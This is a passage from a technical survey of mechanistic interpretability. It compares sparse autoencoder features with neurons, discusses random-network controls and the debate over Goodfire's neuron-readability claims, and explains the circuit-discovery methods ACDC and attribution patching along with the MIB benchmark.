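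| **Correlation with prediction** | | **0.97** | **0.58** |

The score falls because one description can't cover both uses. It would also fall if the explainer had written a bad description, so a low score doesn't prove that a neuron is incomprehensible. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, splits a neuron's activations into groups with distinct meanings and revises the explanation after comparing it with the neuron's real behaviour. For the same neurons, the resulting explanations correlated with the activations significantly better than ones written in a single pass.

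Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. In *detection*, the judge has the easier task of deciding whether a passage activates the feature at all. The result depends heavily on which non-activating passages are included. If they are random text, the descriptions "bridges" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" will both do well, since random text rarely mentions any bridge. To tell them apart, the test needs *hard negatives*, such as passages about the Brooklyn Bridge. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label that fits only selected activating examples as weak evidence, and successful predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require hard negatives and counterexamples that distinguish the feature from similar ones.

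Rare features cause a different problem. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a roughly 90% chance of containing no activations. A judge who answers "no" for every token in such a sample would be right each time, and the test would not reveal that the feature has two meanings.

Even a perfect score on these tests is evidence only about when a feature is active, not about what it contributes to the model's output or whether the model uses it.

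### The first comparisons

At first, very few neurons were judged interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The comparison that made SAEs popular came later in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They took a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained an SAE to describe those neurons' activations with 4,096 features. A human evaluator rated features and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The ratings covered the evaluator's confidence in a hypothesis, how well it fit the activations, how specific it was and whether it made sense of the effect on the output. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, which avoids the problem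 with top examples. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the evaluator couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

That gap is very large, but it comes from a tiny model. If a shortage of neurons forces concepts to share them, we would expect the worst mixing in a network with only 512 neurons.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues (2023), working independently on small Pythia models, used OpenAI's automated scoring to compare SAE features with the model's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. SAE features scored best in the early layers of the residual stream, but their advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. Random directions are a useful baseline because they show how well a direction can score by chance.

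Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to a production model. They chose four features with obvious meanings and had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each against a written description. It judged the strong activations highly consistent with the descriptions and the weaker ones less so. The researchers chose these features because the features were easy to describe, so the result shows only that such features exist. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its description. For example, a feature that activates only on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge may still miss half of them.

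Their comparison with neurons is more informative because it used random samples. Features again scored better than neurons on automated tests. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE had not merely reproduced existing neurons.

In a large study of automated descriptions, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAE features are judged easier to interpret than neurons just because they are rarely active. This is a reasonable worry, because a unit that is inactive on almost every input needs a shorter description than one that always has some value. When the researchers kept only the strongest neuron activations, the SAE features were still much easier to describe.

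Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with neurons without using written descriptions. They took texts labelled by concept and measured how far apart each unit's activations were for different concepts. SAEs separated the concepts better than the models' own neurons did, although making the SAEs sparser did not always improve the separation.

These studies used different models and scoring methods, but all found that SAE features are, on average, easier to describe than neurons, at least when each unit gets one description based on what activates it. It is harder to say whether this makes SAE features good descriptions of the *model*, and the results of later controls were discouraging.

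### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with weights randomized in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs for the trained and random models had similar automated interpretability and reconstruction scores. If SAE features are interpretable because they reveal what a model has learned, the features from the random models should have been much less interpretable.

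An SAE can find interpretable features even in a random transformer, because the transformer still reads ordinary text and each token starts as its own vector in the residual stream. Random layers scramble that vector without necessarily erasing it. The SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "bridge" in a network that has learned nothing about bridges, and any judge will do well with the description "the word 'bridge'".

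The experiment undermines an inference people had been making freely, that a high average score means the features capture something the model computes. It does not show that trained and random models have the same features. An average treats a feature for a single word and a feature for a subtle idea the same if both have accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and using random models as a routine baseline.

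Abstract features also give defenders of SAEs a natural reply. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though they trained the SAE only on text. One feature responded both to code with security vulnerabilities and to discussions of them. Random weights seem unlikely to group these together, since the tokens have nothing in common. But this evidence supports particular features, usually ones that researchers selected, rather than the average feature in a dictionary of millions.

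In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but restricted either the SAE's feature directions or its activation patterns to random values, and trained the rest of the SAE. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Part of this result can be explained by how descriptions are scored. The score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and not on the feature's direction, which is set in the decoder. An SAE with random directions and a trained encoder can therefore have features that respond to sensible things, and a good score shows very little about whether the directions are right. The same study's test of causal editing is more troubling because editing does use the directions, yet the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

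Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. How far this result applies to language models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble their activations, which nobody knows. Still, like the random baselines, it suggests that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and produce features that people can describe without having found the true ones.

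SAE features did score better than neurons, and neither study undermines that comparison. The controls weaken the inference from "easier to describe" to "closer to how the model works", and without that inference there would be little reason to prefer features. A separate doubt is whether two training runs find the same features, which random baselines don't address.

### The features that do most of the work

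Averaging over a dictionary is also flawed because it counts every feature equally, although a few are active far more often than the others. Zhang and Wang argue that researchers should care more about these frequently active features, since they appear in almost every explanation.

They argue that a set of features should supply the basic items of an explanation, which they call *atomic interpretable units* and which a reader can understand without breaking them down further. From this they derive five criteria. Each feature should stand for one concept, and each concept should have one feature. The dictionary should cover all the concepts, contain no dead features and use only a few features on any input. Most earlier work checked whether each feature had a single meaning and paid less attention to duplicates.

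To measure a feature's importance on an input $x$, they compute its *dominance*, the share of the total feature strength that it supplies:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} |z_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Across the SAEs in the study, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the strength on each input. In some SAEs they supplied over 30%.

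Weighting features by dominance can have a large effect on a dictionary's score. If ten of a dictionary's 1,000 features score 0.5 for interpretability and the rest score 0.9, the plain average is 0.896. If those ten features supply 30% of the activation, the average weighted by dominance is only 0.78.

Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs from several model families and found that the most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. They were also more redundant, meaning that distinct features had nearly the same direction. An SAE could therefore pass the usual tests even if its most dominant features are hard to interpret. Sparser SAEs, which should be easier to interpret, also tended to concentrate more of their activation in a few features. For GPT-2 small, this held in 17 of the 18 combinations of dictionary size and SAE type. Zhang and Wang leave open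 whether stronger sparsity splits features into finer parts or mainly suppresses the weaker ones.

However, a dominant feature may have little influence. A feature that is strongly active on nearly every token may reflect something dull that the next layer ignores, in which case a poor description of it would matter little. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on how later layers use a feature. Their interpretability scores come from language models, so they depend on the choice of explainer and judge and on how broad a "single" concept may be. An SAE that fails their test has a problem with its most active features, but passing doesn't rule out that the SAE is describing a random network.

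### The case that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published a long essay arguing against the assumption behind all of this, that neurons are hopeless to interpret. The essay carries some weight because Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, whose example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars did much to convince the field of that assumption.

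Cammarata now considers that example a mistake. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report on the essay in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had looked for a common visual property and found none. The essay also reinterprets a circuit that *Zoom In* presented as superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says no later neuron reads the combination, so the network was not storing a car feature there for later use.

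The most concrete evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons for its concepts will combine unrelated ones in the same neuron.

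For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many current models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two may mean different things. Counting poles separately makes for a fair comparison with SAE features, which can't be negative. But a neuron with two unrelated poles then counts as two clean units, so the 90% isn't directly comparable with older figures for whole neurons.

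Whether a neuron is polysemantic also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this *recursive generalization* and treats the result as one job with offshoots, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. But a determined reader can find a link between almost any two things, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the thresholds one chooses. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

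### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper in November, is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons of each MLP layer among many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The paper tests three ways neurons might have been unreadable.

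The first possibility was that too many neurons matter at once. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

The neurons might also have had too many uses to list. To check, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these pathways into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, but they claim that these neurons have only a few uses.

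Lastly, descriptions might have been too vague to predict anything. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it, and a judge model then used the descriptions in several tests:

- It predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers disabled a neuron and put the simulated values in its place, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
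- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text makes easy negatives. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rocky Mountains. The simulation is a much better test because it checks whether the description preserves what the neuron does for the model, at least when the neuron is strongly active. Writing text that sets a new record is also hard with a wrong description, but this test can't reveal a second meaning that the description leaves out.

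The paper also includes random-direction baselines. These are needed because Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons in image networks looked as meaningful as single neurons. If the same were true here, good descriptions of neurons would show only that agents are good at describing things. The neuron basis is special only to the extent that neurons do better than random directions on the same tests, just as trained SAEs have to do better than partly random SAEs.

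### Support, scepticism and the residual stream

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. But researchers elsewhere had reached related conclusions months before the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

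*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, offers a good explanation for why earlier studies found neurons so confusing. Those studies mostly examined what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap examined what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel's author. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

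That claim is narrower than it may seem, because a neuron could contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another without ever contributing both at once. This matters less when explaining a particular output, because the context usually makes clear which concept is relevant.

The public reception was less measured. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and that three others were sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. All three responded in October, before Tigges and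 colleagues published their measurements.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenged these measurements by repeating the sparsity test on 23 open models. The test removed neurons from each model until its loss had risen by 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. The share of neurons that a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

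The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the same model have a target of between 10 and 150 active features. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the neuron test pruned every layer at once, while researchers usually insert an SAE at one layer and leave the rest of the model intact. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that SAEs still give researchers fewer items to inspect.

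Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse once its shared expert is included. This expert processes every token, and the original test left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. That may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which token it is handling. The 90% figure for neurons with one main job has not yet been independently tested, but inneratom-ai plans to do so.

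Neurons may thus be individually readable, but too many are active on each token to read them all. Fewer SAE features are active on each token, but it is less certain that the model itself uses them. How much this dispute matters for SAEs also depends on where researchers apply them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because the stream has a much greater need to compress and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, an SAE trained on MLP neurons, like the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, addresses a problem that large models may not have. For an SAE on the residual stream, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers can't read neurons instead, because the stream has none.

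## How ACDC searches for circuits automatically

Whether researchers study neurons or features, they have to find out which ones produce a given behaviour and how they connect. ACDC, an algorithm Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates part of that search. It works on attention heads and MLP layers, but a single head can have several functions. Later researchers have run similar searches over SAE features.

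### The step that ACDC automates

Conmy and colleagues looked at how earlier researchers had found circuits by hand and identified a common workflow:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a metric for how well the model performs it.
2. Choose how finely to divide the model, which fixes the nodes and edges of the graph.
3. Patch nodes and edges repeatedly, removing as many as possible without losing the behaviour.

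ACDC automates only the third step. People still make the choices in the first two steps, and afterwards they have to work out what each surviving component does.

The Greater-Than task illustrates the first step. GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. The metric is the total probability of the numbers above 17 minus the total probability of the rest. Each prompt also needs a corrupted partner that should not trigger the behaviour. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already worked out this circuit by hand. For their corrupted prompts, they used start years ending in 01, which leave almost any two-digit ending possible.

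For the second step, a researcher can treat each head as one node or split it into its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys set the head's attention weights, and the values hold the content that it moves. The graph can also have separate nodes for each token position. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a later component can read directly from any earlier one. The graph for GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when its heads are split into queries, keys and values.

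### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the full graph, $G$, and prunes a copy of it, $H$. It first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and saves every activation. Then it works backwards from the output:

1. Take the next node, beginning with the output, and pick one of the edges that enter it.
2. Send the corrupted value along that edge. Edges that ACDC has already removed carry corrupted values too.
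3. Measure how far the model's next-token predictions are now from those of the full model.
4. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then go on to the next node.

The distance is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under the first. If $p_G(t)$ and $p_H(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ in the full model and the pruned one, then

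$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_t p_G(t)\,\log\frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}$$

averaged over the prompts. ACDC removes an edge if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\mathrm{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $H_{\mathrm{new}}$ is $H$ without that edge. This rule compares each removal with the graph as it stands, so small losses can add up. A hundred removals that each cost slightly less than $\tau$ could together move the predictions by almost $100\tau$.

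The graph and KL values in this example are made up. Three heads, A, B and C, read from the input and write to the output. A and B both copy the right name, and either is enough by itself. C contributes almost nothing. The threshold is 0.1, and ACDC tests C first, then B, then A.

| Edge tested | KL before | KL without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Remove |
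| B → output | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | Remove |
| A → output | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Keep |
| input → C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | Remove |
| input → B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | Remove |
| input → A | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Keep |

Removing B doesn't change the output, because A still supplies the name. When ACDC then tests A, no other head is left to supply the name, so A stays. The result is the circuit input → A → output. If ACDC had tested A before B, it would have returned input → B → output instead. Neither circuit shows that the model has two heads that can supply the name, and changing the threshold wouldn't help, since the first removal has exactly zero effect on the output.

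Conmy and colleagues showed that ACDC can miss part of a circuit, using a tiny transformer with two heads. Its MLP computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, which equals 1 if either head outputs 1, so it acts as a logical OR. ACDC found only one of the two heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that this matters because researchers often test whether a circuit is complete by removing it from the model, which should destroy the behaviour. Removing one head is enough if both feed an AND gate, but with an OR gate, the head that the circuit left out still produces the behaviour.

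Searching more thoroughly doesn't solve this. An algorithm in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes through the components repeatedly until it can't remove any more without breaking a faithfulness requirement. ACDC makes only one pass, so it can keep edges that later removals have made unnecessary. Repeated passes would remove those edges, but they wouldn't bring B back, because they never restore anything.

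GPT-2 small has real backups of this kind, the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the behaviour disappears when they patch each group. The main name movers scored only 0.14, while their backups scored 0.74. The researchers then repeated the measurement while holding various later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate for the patch. This time the main heads scored higher, as one would expect, with 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

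The order of the search can matter even without a deliberate OR gate. On a task about repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results when ACDC went through the heads of each layer in increasing numerical order. A head's number is an arbitrary label, so a good method shouldn't depend on it.

### What ACDC recovered

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in their circuit. The absence of false positives is impressive, but ACDC found only about a quarter of the 262 edges that Conmy and colleagues count in the hand-made circuit. This run used the task's own metric, the difference in probability, rather than KL divergence.

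For IOI, ACDC with KL divergence returned nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. With whole heads as nodes, the run took eight minutes on one GPU. ACDC missed 10.7 and 11.10, the two heads that lower the model's score for the right answer. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges and found both, along with several heads that weren't in the original circuit.

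Conmy and colleagues compared methods across thresholds using *ROC curves*, treating the hand-made circuits as correct. At each threshold, they measured the share of the circuit's edges that a method kept and the share of all other edges that it kept by mistake. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing. They tested ACDC alongside two older methods, which they adapted to use corrupted activations. *Subnetwork Probing* uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. *Head Importance Score for Pruning* (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

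| Task | Metric | Replacement value | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| IOI | Logit difference | Corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| IOI | KL divergence | Zero | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | Corrupted prompt | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
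| List reversal | Squared distance | Corrupted prompt | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |
| List reversal | Squared distance | Zero | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |

ACDC beat both alternatives on every language task when it used KL divergence and corrupted prompts, but other settings gave very different results. The famous 68-edge circuit is a good result from a setting in which ACDC did poorly overall, scoring only 0.461 across all thresholds.

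Logit difference does badly partly because pruning can raise it above the full model's value, so that the pruned model performs the task more strongly than the original. Removing head 10.7, for example, raises the logit difference, so ACDC counts this as an improvement and drops the head at any threshold. In one early IOI run, the pruned graph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, from well below the full model's to well above it.

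The list-reversal model comes from *tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so its true circuit is known exactly. ACDC recovered this circuit and a second tracr circuit perfectly with zeros, but with corrupted prompts it failed on the first and scored 0.679 on the second. Yet zeros made ACDC worse at finding the circuits in language models. Researchers using ACDC on a new behaviour don't know the circuit in advance, so they can't tell which setting to trust.

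The hand-made circuits aren't fully reliable either. In one test task, a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. ACDC returned a circuit of 34 edges, close to the hand-made circuit's 37. But the full model scores the right name above wrong ones by an average logit difference of 0.48, while the hand-made circuit scores wrong names higher by 1.6 and ACDC's circuit does so by 1.7. ACDC had matched the hand-made circuit without recovering the model's behaviour. A larger ACDC circuit of 258 edges favoured the right name by 0.58, slightly more than the full model.

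Conmy and colleagues got more encouraging results from a separate control. They shuffled the weights of their models, which destroys the algorithms, and checked whether the methods could still find subgraphs that imitated the original model. All three methods did much worse on the shuffled models than on the trained ones. HISP and Subnetwork Probing were somewhat more prone than ACDC to find circuits that weren't there.

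Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that sensitivity to settings extends well beyond ACDC. They compared seven earlier studies, no two of which had used the same patching procedure. The studies differed in whether they patched nodes or edges, what values they substituted, and whether they patched every token position or only some. Small changes in these choices often gave the same circuit a very different score. Miller and colleagues conclude that the procedure partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result for the search itself. On IOI, searches with different combinations of corruption and metric find different subsets of the heads, and none finds the whole circuit.

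### Attribution patching

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge. GPT-2 small has nearly 33,000 edges, and larger models have far more. Testing each edge becomes infeasible when the nodes are neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum, Nanda and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. Suppose an edge carries the value $e_{\mathrm{clean}}$ on the normal prompt and $e_{\mathrm{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, and $L$ is the metric. Patching the edge changes the metric by approximately

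$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\mathrm{corr}} - e_{\mathrm{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e = e_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

The gradient is the slope of the metric at the clean value, and the formula assumes that this slope stays constant up to the corrupted value. If an edge carries a single number that falls by 2, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted values for every edge, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by the size of the estimate and keep the top $k$. They call this method *edge attribution patching* (EAP).

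EAP can't use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. Before any patching, the model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum. The slope at a minimum is zero, so every edge would score zero. EAP therefore needs a task-specific metric, such as logit difference.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation task. EAP had the larger area under the ROC curve on two of the three, and ACDC with KL divergence won on the third. So a method with three passes did about as well as one with thousands. (Syed and colleagues write that ACDC's cost grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but it tests each edge only once, so the cost grows with the number of edges.)

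EAP's estimates were surprisingly poor. On the documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. The ranking can still be useful despite such errors, as long as the important edges stay near the top. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, and they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

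### Where the estimates go wrong

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. When only one key changes, the attention weight on it follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. If the head's score for a token falls from 6 to 0 on the corrupted prompt, the attention weight drops from 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.015, or 3% of the true drop.

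The other is cancellation, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% makes it −0.9975 and the estimated total 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. For queries and keys, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. To disrupt cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the estimates. This still takes far less compute than patching every component. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first, then check the top ones by real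 patching. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a limit on how large an effect the method may have missed.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) suggests that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than from curvature at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When Zhang and Wang corrected the estimates for MLP neurons using only local curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

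They propose adding the next term of the Taylor series. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Computing it takes one extra backward pass for each component. The size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate, so researchers can correct only the components with high scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

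Even a perfect estimate would only describe the effect of patching one component by itself. In the example with heads A and B, the true effect of patching either one is zero, so a method that ranks edges one by one would put both at the bottom, whereas ACDC keeps one of them.

### How the methods rank today

Since these studies used different tasks and settings, their scores are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and fixes the corrupted partner for every prompt. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 50%. The benchmark patches everything outside each circuit and computes its faithfulness:

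$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that behaves just like the full model scores 1.

The benchmark has two overall scores. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average of $f$ over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average of $|1 - f|$, so 0 is best. CPR rewards circuits for doing the task strongly, even more strongly than the model does, while CMD rewards them for matching the model. These are some of the CMD scores:

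| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP with *integrated gradients* did best on average. This version averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and normal inputs, which helps with saturation. In the attention example, averaging the slope over the whole path from 6 to 0 would give exactly the right answer.

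Scoring nodes instead of edges did badly, probably because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges. This may also help explain why HISP trailed in the 2023 comparison, since its adapted score is nearly the same formula applied to nodes. Exact patching wasn't always the best method. Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples, and it too measures each edge separately.

These tables omit ACDC, but other tests include it. *InterpBench* (2024) uses transformers trained to contain known circuits, which behave more like ordinary models than tracr's do. ACDC beat Subnetwork Probing there and was not significantly different from EAP with integrated gradients. In *IBCircuit* (2026), a newer method based on information theory beat ACDC on IOI but did worse on Greater-Than. ACDC is therefore still competitive in accuracy on small models, and its main disadvantage is the amount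 of computation it needs.

Later entrants have raised the MIB scores a lot. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Its CMD was 0.03, no better than EAP's. Another team improved the choice of edges by discarding those whose estimated effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others.

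*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then took first place with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns a score for every edge by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ edges with the highest scores and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Because the same scores have to work at every size, the small circuits are contained in the large ones, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

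A faithful copy of the model would have a CPR of about 1, so these circuits, with a CPR of 5.6, favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw in CPR. They also note that large circuits dominate the average, so even a random ordering of edges scores about 0.25. Their method also did well on their alternative measure, which gives small circuits more weight and counts only how often the circuit prefers the right answer.

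Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two tests for properties that faithfulness doesn't measure. They patch the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour the model loses, then measure how much the same patch harms its performance on other tasks. A circuit full of general-purpose heads would pass the first test and fail the second. Their method patches sets of heads together during training, so it can detect backup heads that methods scoring one head at a time would miss. In a single untuned run, it beat the published Matryoshka circuits on both tests and on CMD.

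## What Conmy and Nanda showed with SAE features in 2024

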